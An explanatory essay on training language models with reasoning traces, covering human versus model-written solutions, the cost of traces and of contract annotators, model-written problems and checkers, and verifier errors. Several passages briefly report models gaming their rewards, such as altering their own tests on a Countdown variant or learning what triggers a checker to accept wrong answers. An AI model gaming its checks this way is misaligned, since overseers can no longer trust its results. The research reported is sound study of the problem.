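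To test the explanation, the researchers had the 27-billion-parameter model paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17 to 20 percent. It raised a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's score from 30 to 37 percent, compared with 34 percent when that model was trained on the larger model's correct solutions. So the content of the human solutions was good, and much of the problem was their wording.

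Average surprisal is still a crude predictor of which traces help. The paraphrases lowered perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873, which seems too small a change to explain the gains. The thoroughly flawed traces had a surprisal of 0.59, about the same as the correct ones, but training on them made the student worse. The student would also learn nothing from a perfectly familiar trace. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) therefore combines surprisal with rank, the number of tokens to which the student gives a higher probability, to find traces that are both informative and close to what the student would write. A "3" with a probability of 0.2 has rank 0 if every alternative is less likely, and rank 1 if the student gives 0.7 to "4". The surprisal is the same in both cases, but only in the first is "3" the student's most likely token.

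Whether a trace is familiar to a student model depends on more than whether a human or a model wrote it. *Weasel* (2026), a paper on models that operate websites, found that some reasoning models got worse after fine-tuning on traces from a different model or annotation process. The paper fixed this by showing the student each correct action and having it write its own reasoning for it. An unfamiliar style may more easily disrupt models that already have a settled way of reasoning than the students in most distillation projects, which had not yet learned to write long traces.

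### Speaking instead of writing

If human solutions fail because people write them after solving the problem, recording people while they think should work better. Simonds and Lau (2024) tried this in *REL*, some months before the NVIDIA experiment. Simonds solved old AIME problems aloud, and speech-to-text software captured the false starts. One transcript includes a misreading of the question, a correction, and a guess that the problem "looks like a Markov chain".

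After fine-tuning on 100 of these worked solutions, GPT-4o mini solved 18.9 percent of the test problems, up from 6.7 percent. Fine-tuning on the standard published solutions, even 1,000 of them, left it at 4 to 6 percent and made its answers shorter. The larger GPT-4o rose from 12.0 to 22.2 percent with the worked solutions, and to 27.8 percent after three further rounds in which it wrote its own solutions and corrected them with hints.

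GPT-4o mini and o1-mini expanded the human transcripts with more brainstorming and checking, and a person then edited the result. Some of the benefit could therefore come from distillation from o1-mini or from more familiar wording. The study doesn't compare these traces with ordinary ones from a reasoning model, and it is inconsistent about whether the test problems came from the 2024 exam or, like the training problems, from earlier years. Each score is based on only 90 attempts.

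Simonds and Lau could not prompt models to explore simpler cases on their own, and the fine-tuned models used that strategy only if the human examples had shown it. But human mistakes in algebra made the models' calculations worse, so the researchers removed most of those mistakes.

### Letting the student rewrite expert solutions

Human solutions are most valuable on problems that no available model can solve, because there are no correct model-written traces to train on. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) collected human solutions to 417 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts. Fine-tuning directly on these solutions made the model worse on other problems. STaR's rationalisation, which gives the model the answer and has it write the reasoning, also made it worse because the model could not find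 valid steps.

What worked was to have the student rewrite each expert solution in its own style, filling in the steps that a human reader would not need. For Qwen3 models, which already write long traces, the researchers built the new text one token at a time:

1. The student proposes a token without seeing the expert solution.
2. A frozen copy of the same model, which can see the solution, calculates how likely it would have been to write that token.
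3. If the probability is above a threshold, the token stays. Otherwise the copy chooses one.

This process preserves the student's checking and backtracking, while the copy keeps the trace heading towards the expert's solution. The copy can also jump to a result it has seen without deriving it. The training objective therefore moves the student towards the copy that sees the full solution and away from a second copy that sees only the intermediate results.

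Training a model on fewer than 1,000 expert solutions that it had first reworded raised its pass@128 by up to 31 percent. Pass@128 is the share of problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. Qwen3 models trained on 669 olympiad proofs used half as many tokens to do about as well as they had before this training. The gains are mainly on measures that allow many attempts, and the tests of Qwen3 allowed at most 4,096 tokens of reasoning, less than half of R1's average on competition problems. Still, the results show that expert solutions contain ideas a model can use once it has put them in its own words.

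### Human examples of the finished product

People can also supply examples of good results and leave the reasoning to the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine such examples with a checker in a method called VARL. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell human outputs from the model's, and the reward is

R = c × D,

where c is the checker's usual reward of 1 or 0, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person produced it. A corrected program that passes its tests earns 0.8 if it looks like a human fix with D = 0.8, and 0.1 if the model has rewritten everything and D is 0.1. A program that fails earns nothing, however human it looks.

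In experiments with VARL, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix bugs, using 22,000 human fixes. VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent and kept the changes small. Reinforcement learning with only a checker raised accuracy about as much, but the model tended to rewrite programs from scratch. Fine-tuning on the human fixes also kept the changes small but did little for accuracy. For story writing, a judge model replaced the checker. More than half the stories from ordinary reinforcement learning had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of human stories, while VARL stayed much closer to the human mix of tones.

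VARL also nearly eliminated cheating on a version of Countdown in which the model could alter its own tests, but OpenAI's o4-mini had written the demonstrations for that task. In the bug-fixing experiment, the discriminator never saw the model's reasoning. The results therefore support using human examples as a standard of style, but they are not evidence about whether people write better traces.

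*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) reports an even stronger result for demonstrations. In its tasks, a model must identify a fault in another model's training, calculate some quantities and give corrected settings. A program scores each answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 0.309 on the harder tasks. Fine-tuning on 1,200 demonstrations raised its score to 0.828, while 60 steps of GRPO from the same starting point raised it to only 0.325. Running GRPO after the fine-tuning added 0.002, too little to distinguish from zero.

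The demonstrations were perfect answers from the program that generated the tasks, so neither a person nor a language model wrote them. The run of 60 steps was also very short compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and the experiment tested only one small model with one random seed. Still, it illustrates the advantage of imitation when a model rarely succeeds unaided. After fine-tuning, the model usually repeated the same mistake in every attempt. On 95 of the 160 harder tasks that it had not fully solved, all three test attempts earned identical scores, which gives GRPO no training signal.

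## What a trace costs and what people are still paid to do

A long reasoning trace costs a few cents when a model writes it and at least a hundred dollars when a person does. Developers would therefore have good reason to use model-written traces even if both kinds taught a model equally well. But their spending on human work has grown quickly since DeepSeek released R1, because they now hire people to write problems and grading criteria and to build simulated workplaces for training models.

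### The price of R1's traces

DeepSeek published the computing cost of training R1 from its base model. *DeepSeek-R1* assumes that an H800, the Nvidia chip DeepSeek used, rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The fine-tuning data contain 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens. Spread across all of them, $10,000 averages 1.2 cents per example. But many of the general examples were reused, and if the whole $10,000 went on the 627,000 reasoning examples, the average was 1.6 cents.

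DeepSeek could not have made these traces without first training R1-Zero, so it is fair to add some of that cost. Dividing the entire $294,000 among the examples gives 37 cents each, which is too high because it includes training done after the data were finished. R1-Zero's own 5.3 million traces, right and wrong, cost 3.8 cents each, including the updates to the model.

The table leaves out the pretraining of the base model, earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, all salaries, and the annotators who rewrote and checked some of the traces. The $294,000 is the cost of adding reasoning to a model DeepSeek already had, using mostly existing problems and answers.

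### The price of a human solution

A developer who buys a solution from a person through a staffing company pays roughly

price = h × w × 1.5,

where h is the number of hours the writer needs and w is the hourly pay. The factor of 1.5 comes from Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies professionals to AI developers. It passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to them, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

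Advertised pay varies widely. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes an advertisement leading to Mercor that offered copywriting work from $45 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour.

The writing time is based on an assumed speed of 500 to 2,000 words an hour. At three-quarters of a word per token, a trace of 5,355 tokens is about 4,000 words, so a person would need two to eight hours to write out that much reasoning. Mercor's writers spent several hours on each task in the project that ifeng describes, though they also had to write the question and the grading criteria.

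With these figures, the price runs from $135 (two hours at $45) to $4,800 (eight hours at $400). Even the lower price is about 370 times the 37 cents calculated for R1's examples and about 11,000 times the 1.2 cents. At $135 per example, DeepSeek's whole fine-tuning dataset would have cost $109 million.

Actual prices for records of human work fall within this range. Chinese developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of one user's actions in an application, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). A complete record of a workplace task can cost about 10,000 yuan ($1,500).

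Much of the gap comes from length. Zhu and colleagues calculate that solutions average 52 words in GSM8K and 90 in MATH, compared with 3,937 in one of the OpenThoughts datasets. If a GSM8K solution takes ten minutes at $45 an hour, the developer pays $11.25. At that rate, the 750,000 solutions in OpenAI's 2021 extrapolation would cost about $8.4 million. A large developer could afford that today, but such short solutions would not contain the exploration that makes long traces useful.

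### When a person is cheaper

A developer who keeps only correct traces also pays for the wrong ones. If the model solves a problem with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average to produce one correct trace, so

cost of a correct trace = cost of one attempt / p.

R1 wrote more than 18,000 tokens on the hardest competition problems. The table uses that length and two prices. The first is $2.32 per million tokens, which is DeepSeek's $10,000 divided by the tokens the company kept. It slightly overstates the price of an attempt because the $10,000 also covered some discarded text. The second, $25 per million tokens, is assumed for a more expensive model.

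| Share of attempts that succeed | Attempts per correct trace | Cost at $2.32 per million tokens | Cost at $25 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 4 | $0.17 | $1.80 |
| 1 percent | 100 | $4.18 | $45 |
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 | $42 | $450 |
| 0.01 percent | 10,000 | $418 | $4,500 |

A $135 human solution is cheaper than sampling from the model when the model succeeds less than once in about 3,200 attempts at the lower price, or less than once in about 300 at the higher price. If the model never succeeds, more sampling wastes money, and the developer needs a person or a stronger model.

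These figures assume that checking an attempt costs nothing, which is nearly true if a program does it. If a person has to read every attempt, the reader soon costs far more than the model. Suppose judging a solution takes a tenth as long as writing one, at the same pay. Ten readings then cost as much as one written solution, so having the person write the solution is cheaper whenever fewer than one attempt in ten is good. Many professional tasks have no automatic checker, so a reliable way of grading them is valuable.

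### What developers buy now

A solution written by a person provides one training example, while a checker can score any number of attempts at the same problem. If a task costs $1,500 to build and is attempted 1,000 times, it adds $1.50 to the cost of each attempt. This helps explain why, as Huxiu reports, developers' demand has moved from labels to tasks, checkers and environments (simulated settings where a model can act and see the results).

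According to ifeng, AI companies have paid billions of dollars in total for professionals to define good work in fields without automatic tests, such as financial analysis and advertising. On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Such lists can become the rubrics that developers use as rewards. People still write some solutions, partly as a basis for grading what models write.

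Simulated workplaces are a newer product. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that Mercor's chief executive, Foody, had backed (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Foody writes that Deeptune had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

Mercor's growth shows how much developers are willing to pay. *Mercor*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, estimates the company's annualised revenue at $34.6 million at the end of 2024, $760 million a year later and $3 billion at the end of October 2026. These figures are gross, before Mercor pays its contractors. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

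茄子 reports that a financial document lists revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models). If two-thirds went to contractors, they earned about $410 million, roughly 1,400 times the computing cost in DeepSeek's table. The money covered work on many models and many kinds of task, so it is not comparable with the cost of R1, but it does show that human work is still a significant expense even though traces are cheap.

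Other suppliers have grown too. Scale AI, an older data-labelling company, was worth more than $29 billion when Meta invested in 2025. Investors valued AfterQuery, which sells training data, at $300 million in April 2026 and reportedly at $3.2 billion by September, according to TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*. UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating a valuation of $2.5 billion.

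The six largest Chinese AI labs also spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The estimate includes some reinforcement learning environments but gives no separate figure for them. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

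Valuations reflect what investors expect, and Mercor relies for its revenue on a few customers who could stop buying. Mercor forecasts that foundation-model companies will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. It expects most of the rest to come from start-ups and large businesses that want to test or adapt models.

The data these companies sell vary in quality. Huxiu reports that developers have begun to test whether purchased data improve their models, and have blacklisted suppliers of disorderly data. Some sellers reportedly have experts endorse data that models wrote, so a developer that pays for human expertise may not get human writing. Even well-known tasks can be faulty. OpenAI stopped using the software test SWE-bench Verified, and a review found substantive problems in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks examined. Training on such tasks can reward a bad solution or fail to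 reward a correct one.

### Pay and working conditions

Foody writes that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network. Only about 30,000 professionals, equal to 0.6 percent of that network, work through it in a given week, according to ifeng. If 30,000 people shared the estimated $410 million evenly over 26 weeks, each would have earned about $525 a week, or less than 12 hours' pay at $45 an hour. The calculation combines figures from different sources, but it suggests that the work is part-time or irregular for most contractors.

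Applicants for this work do a 20-minute video interview with an AI interviewer, according to Contrary Research. ifeng follows one applicant, a former journalist given the pseudonym Katya, who had moved into content marketing and lost that work to automation. Before starting, she had to pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Nobody told her which company's model she was training or what the project was for.

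Katya liked the work and thought it paid well. Two days after she started, Mercor paused the project, then cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the income for a deposit on a flat. Mercor then offered her a job grading chatbot conversations. She signed the contract on a Sunday evening, and the online induction began 45 minutes later. She worked until she had to sleep, afraid that this project would disappear too. Most of the workers in the article asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Their accounts show how insecure the work can be, but not how common such experiences are.

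General annotators earn much less than specialists. In late 2025 Mercor abruptly ended a project for Meta that employed about 5,000 people. Its pay for Meta labelling work fell from $21 to $16 an hour, although Mercor said the replacement project would offer steadier tasks and allow more hours. An attorney paid $400 an hour earns 25 times the new rate. The shift to harder tasks has raised what developers will pay for scarce knowledge, but it has not protected people whose work many others can do.

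Mercor also collects a lot of information about its workers and clients. In 2026 it suffered a breach of about four terabytes of data, according to Huxiu, and now faces class-action lawsuits. Meta suspended its work with the company and had not resumed it by July.

### Models that write problems and checkers

People may not keep these jobs for long either, because models can write problems and checkers as well as solutions. DeepSeek automated part of this work for R1 by having one of its models write programs that generated test inputs for 7,655 programming-contest problems it had collected without their original tests. To judge the tests, the team still needed contest submissions already known to be correct or incorrect. It used the correct ones to remove invalid tests and the incorrect ones to find tests that exposed mistakes.

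In *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026), models write whole families of problems, called environments. An environment built from the apple problem would pick three numbers a, b and c, ask how many apples a cafeteria has after starting with a, using b and buying c, and check that the answer equals a − b + c. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring", and had it write eight environments for each. The same model then reviewed the environments for flaws, and the researchers also dropped those whose problems did not get harder as intended. The remaining 418 environments generated 16,000 training problems.

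After reinforcement learning on these problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 65.9 to 75.2 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, and from 9.8 to 14.0 percent on the 2024 AIME. On a harder version of BIG-Bench Hard, it rose from 11.2 to 14.3 percent, barely above the 13.1 percent it would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each task. The BIG-Bench Hard result is also weaker evidence because the researchers derived many of the keywords from its problems. They consider leakage unlikely because each keyword is only a word or two, but the choice of topics still favoured the test.

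He and colleagues also compared ways of computing the reward. The trained model scored 75.2 percent on BIG-Bench Hard with model-written checkers, and 68.8 percent when Claude solved each problem in words and the reward depended on matching its answer. A model can write a correct rule for checking a Sudoku grid even if it often fails to solve one. On the harder test, however, the two rewards gave nearly the same result.

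The variety of environments also mattered. With the total number of problems fixed at about 16,000, training on 400 environments gave 75.2 percent, compared with 69.9 percent for 100 and 71.2 percent for 25. People still had a small role. The researchers chose the sources of the keywords, added some about algorithms by hand, and removed topics that a program could not check.

Zhu and colleagues built CHIMERA, a dataset of 9,225 problems with short answers, starting from a few broad subjects, such as physics. OpenAI's GPT-5 divided these into 1,179 topics and wrote doctoral-level problems with answers. GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, both had to approve each problem. An open Qwen model wrote the traces. The calls to commercial models cost about $2,000, or 22 cents per problem, not counting the computing for the traces and the training.

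Training on CHIMERA raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 65.8 to 70.1 percent on GPQA Diamond and from 81.6 to 86.9 percent on the 2024 AIME. The gains were statistically significant on five of seven tests. To isolate the effect of the problems, the researchers took an equal number from OpenThoughts, had the same Qwen model write new traces for them, and trained a model on these in the same way. The model trained on CHIMERA scored 2.5 points higher on average, so model-written problems can be at least as useful for training as those in an established collection.

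It is less certain how many of the problems are correct. The 4-billion-parameter model solved only 37.5 percent of them before training, which the researchers take as a sign of difficulty, but wrong official answers would also lower the score. Two models ranked GPT-5's problems above human-written ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. One, o4-mini, had already approved the CHIMERA problems, but the other, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same ranking. The researchers did not have people check the problems on a large scale, because hiring experts in so many fields would have been slow and expensive.

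In self-play, a model learns from problems that it sets itself. Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, tested a version that starts from human material: templates made from GSM8K problems, in which a program can change the numbers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote problems while it trained on them. It could change the setting, add irrelevant details, or alter the mathematics and work out a new answer. The system favoured problems with a high learnability score,

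learnability = p × (1 − p),

where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. The score is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and 0 when it always or never succeeds, in which case GRPO would learn nothing.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The two harder variants add one or two clauses to the grade-school problems.

| Training | Grade-school problems | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | MATH-500 |
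|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 77.4 | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on the templates | 85.4 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 62.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on rewritten problems | 94.1 | 83.7 | 65.5 | 69.6 |

Training on the templates alone made the model worse, probably because they were too easy and too similar for a model that had already been carefully trained. Rewriting them helped, although the gain on MATH-500 was well within the margin of error. The runs also took longer because the model had to write and test problems as well as solve them.

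GPT-5 mini, acting as the judge, rejected as invalid 44 percent of the rewritten problems from the original model when it used all three kinds of rewriting, and 37 percent of those from the trained model. In one example from the paper, a fog bank crosses a 72-mile city while its speed "decreases uniformly" to half its initial value. The official answer of 384 minutes is right if the speed falls steadily over time, but the answer is about 399 minutes if it falls steadily with distance.

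Before training, the learnability score helped filter out bad problems, because the model rarely matched a wrong official answer. After training, high-scoring problems were instead more likely to be invalid. Röpke and colleagues suggest that new, correct problems at the right difficulty become harder to find as the model improves, so flawed ones make up more of what remains. They propose training the model to write better problems as well as to solve them. Until that works, a developer who relies on self-play needs an independent check from a program, a stronger model or a person.

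All three projects worked on puzzles, mathematics or science questions with short answers. None involved writing the grading criteria for a legal memo or reproducing how a particular company handles its accounts, the kind of knowledge Foody says models lack. Some of that work could also be automated. As in the medical experiments with rubrics, a person may need to supply only a good reference answer, and a model can write the criteria. Mercor already spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries.

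## Wrong reasoning behind right answers, and loss of variety

Model-written traces take little human work to collect, partly because a program can check their final answers. But checking answers doesn't separate sound solutions from those that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and it doesn't keep a model's solutions varied. Both problems can grow with each round of training a model on its own traces.

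### Right answers from wrong steps

A trace for the apple problem might read "23 − 20 = 4, and 4 + 6 = 9, so the answer is 9". The first result is one too high and the second is one too low, so the final answer is right. A checker rewards this trace as much as a correct solution.

A guess can also succeed, especially on multiple-choice questions. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) gives the probability of an undeserved reward as

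P(wrong reasoning) × P(right answer | wrong reasoning).

Suppose a model reasons soundly in 10 percent of its attempts at a question with five options, and guesses at random in the rest. Sound reasoning gives the right answer in 10 percent of attempts and luck does in another 18 percent (0.9 × 0.2), so nearly two-thirds of the rewarded traces are flawed. If the answer were a whole number from 0 to 999, as on the AIME, random guesses would account for fewer than one in 100 rewarded traces.

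Models do better than random guessing, though. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer competition problems without reasoning, and collected its 64 most likely answers to each. The right answer was among them for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the test.

Mang and colleagues also sorted the model's flawed traces into six kinds. Some relied on a numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Others contained a "miracle step", where the correct result appears after confused working that does not lead to it. On problems with miracle steps, the right answer was among the 64 candidates 83 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other kinds of flaw. They suspect that the model had memorised some answers in pretraining and gave them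 when its derivation failed, but their evidence is only a correlation.

Flawed traces are more common on harder problems. *ProcessBench* (2024) reports errors in 3.5 percent of solutions with correct answers on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad problems. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define flaws differently. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues let annotators ignore minor slips that did not affect the answer, while Mang and colleagues counted them. Both definitions cover errors that cancel out, missing essential steps and assumptions that happen to hold.

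Mang and colleagues also tested stronger models on 32 problems where all of the small model's correct answers had come from flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose these problems to provoke such errors, and the models date from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current models make them on ordinary problems.

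In GRPO, a trace that reaches the right answer by luck has the most effect when the rest of its group fails, but how much harm this does is less clear. Guha et al. and Du et al. found that student models could learn well from traces with wrong answers, while Chandra et al. saw clear damage once a quarter of the traces were wrong throughout. An isolated error is probably harmless, but repeatedly rewarding miracle steps, which jump to the right answer without deriving it, could teach a model to skip the derivation.

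To discourage such steps, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem. They trained a small reward model to score traces against the rubrics, and used its scores instead of the answer check in reinforcement learning. With 1,024 attempts per AIME problem, the resulting model found at least one correct answer with sound reasoning for 62.6 percent of problems, compared with 26.7 percent after training on final answers. Miracle steps fell by 71 percent, though harmless slips became more common as the traces grew longer. Gemini also judged which test solutions were sound, so it influenced both the training and the result. The researchers compared its judgments with human ones and found good agreement and no bias towards their model.

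### Checkers that get the answer wrong

A checker can also misjudge the final answer. The answers "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a program that compares text may reject one of them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers rejected 14 percent of correct mathematical responses on average. According to *TinyV* (2025), the most common causes of these errors are differences in language, formatting and notation.

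In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) collect results from 58 studies of such errors. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers were run on the same set of answers, all equivalent to the correct ones, and accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of them. On general science questions, rule-based checkers recognised only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers. Software tests more often make the opposite error, accepting wrong programs. For 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker found a faulty patch that passed the tests. Some judge models can also wrongly accept a response that consists of a single colon.

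If the errors are random, a short calculation predicts their effect. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b. A wrong trace then earns a on average, a right one earns 1 − b, and the difference is

J = 1 − a − b.

GRPO compares traces within a group, so learning depends on the differences between their rewards. A checker's J is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A checker that accepts 86 percent of right answers and 1 percent of wrong ones has J = 0.85, which should slow learning only a little. At J = 0 the reward contains no information about correctness, and below 0 wrong answers receive higher rewards on average.

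Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions. The formula gives a J of only 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for only 30 percent of the questions were reversed, so J alone does not determine the outcome.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging. When researchers rigged a checker to accept wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a correct checker. Models can also learn to avoid wrongful rejection. One model answered in Chinese when the checker rejected answers in English. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so their error rates overstate the danger. But even a low rate of wrongly accepting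 answers can be serious if the model learns what triggers the error.

The remedy depends on whether the checker rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. The method in *TinyV* uses a small language model to recheck only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that it improved scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 percent slower. For software tests, one study sampled 16 programs per task to find the weakest test suites. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the wrongful acceptances.

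### Letting the model vote on the answer

*TTRL* (2025) describes a way to train on problems that have no answer key. The model writes many traces for a problem, and each trace that ends in the most common answer gets a reward of 1. If most attempts at the apple problem end in 9, the correct answer, the rewards are the same as a checker would give. If six of 16 attempts end in 27 and four in 9, training pushes the model towards 27.

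Many individual rewards are correct even when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose two of 16 attempts agree on a wrong answer, one is right, and the other 13 give 13 different wrong answers. Those 13 get 0, as they should, so 13 of the 16 rewards, or 81 percent, are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which, at the start, 37 percent of the majority answers were right but 92 percent of the rewards were correct. The 92 percent figure makes the method look better than it is, because in the example above, the only two attempts that earn a reward are both wrong.

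Voting can still help at first, because a model often reaches the right answer more frequently than any single wrong one. Training on the 2024 AIME problems without their answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on those problems from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. *TTRL* reports that a trained model can outperform the majority vote of the model before training.

Longer training makes the model's most common answer more common, whether or not it is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when the reward comes from voting, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 steps, while the reward from voting kept rising. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) confirms that wrong majorities were the main cause of such failures by showing that training became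 stable when the researchers left them out.

Whether voting helps, and for how long, depends on the model and the number of problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only Qwen models specialised in mathematics benefited reliably. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as its outputs became nearly identical. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites experiments in which training was stable on up to 128 problems but not on 512 or more. It attributes the instability to a direction of parameter change that the problems share, along which their errors add up. Removing that direction prevented the collapse.

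A small amount of outside information also helps. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers, so a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. In another study, correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

### Random rewards

One experiment cast doubt on a series of results about rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct rewards with others, including random ones. The table gives the gains on MATH-500 in percentage points.

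| Reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the majority | 27.1 |
| Agreement with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format | 13.8 |

Random rewards give good and bad traces the same chance of a positive weight, so they can't teach a model which traces are better. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from training on them to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can rise. With a limit of 1.2 times the old value, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, but a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Training therefore tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most. This model mostly reasoned by writing out code without running it, and the share of traces that did so rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

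Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer a different explanation, that the model had seen the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8 percent. Qwen completed none of the problems published after its own release. Much of the apparent gain also came from adjusting to the test's prompt format, because the untrained model scored far higher without the chat template.

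They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data. On these problems, correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse. This is good evidence that random rewards do not teach mathematics, but weaker evidence that memorisation explains the whole effect, because long arithmetic expressions require different skills from competition problems.

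Later work has not settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains, and reports gains on some models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model produced different results when trained on the same traces with the same random rewards. The outcome therefore depends on what the model has already learned, as well as on which traces happen to earn a reward.

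Whatever the mechanism, a gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen2.5 model is weak evidence that a reward works, yet 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Xiong and colleagues' comparison of filtering with GRPO also relied partly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although the methods ranked in the same order on a LLaMA model.

### More right answers from fewer approaches

Correct rewards have a side effect of their own, which scores from a single attempt do not reveal. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

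pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Averaged over a test, pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves the problems, while pass@k at large k measures how many of them it can solve at all. The table uses invented success rates on two problems, in percent, to show how the two measures can move in opposite directions.

| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
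|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30 | 2 | 16.0 | 99.7 |
| After | 95 | 0.1 | 47.6 | 61.3 |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reinforced models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the Minerva problems than its reinforced version. In one training run, pass@1 (the success rate with one attempt) on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 steadily fell.

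The base model could also solve nearly every AIME problem that the reinforced model solved, and it assigned high probability to the reinforced model's traces. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while distillation can introduce new ones from a teacher.

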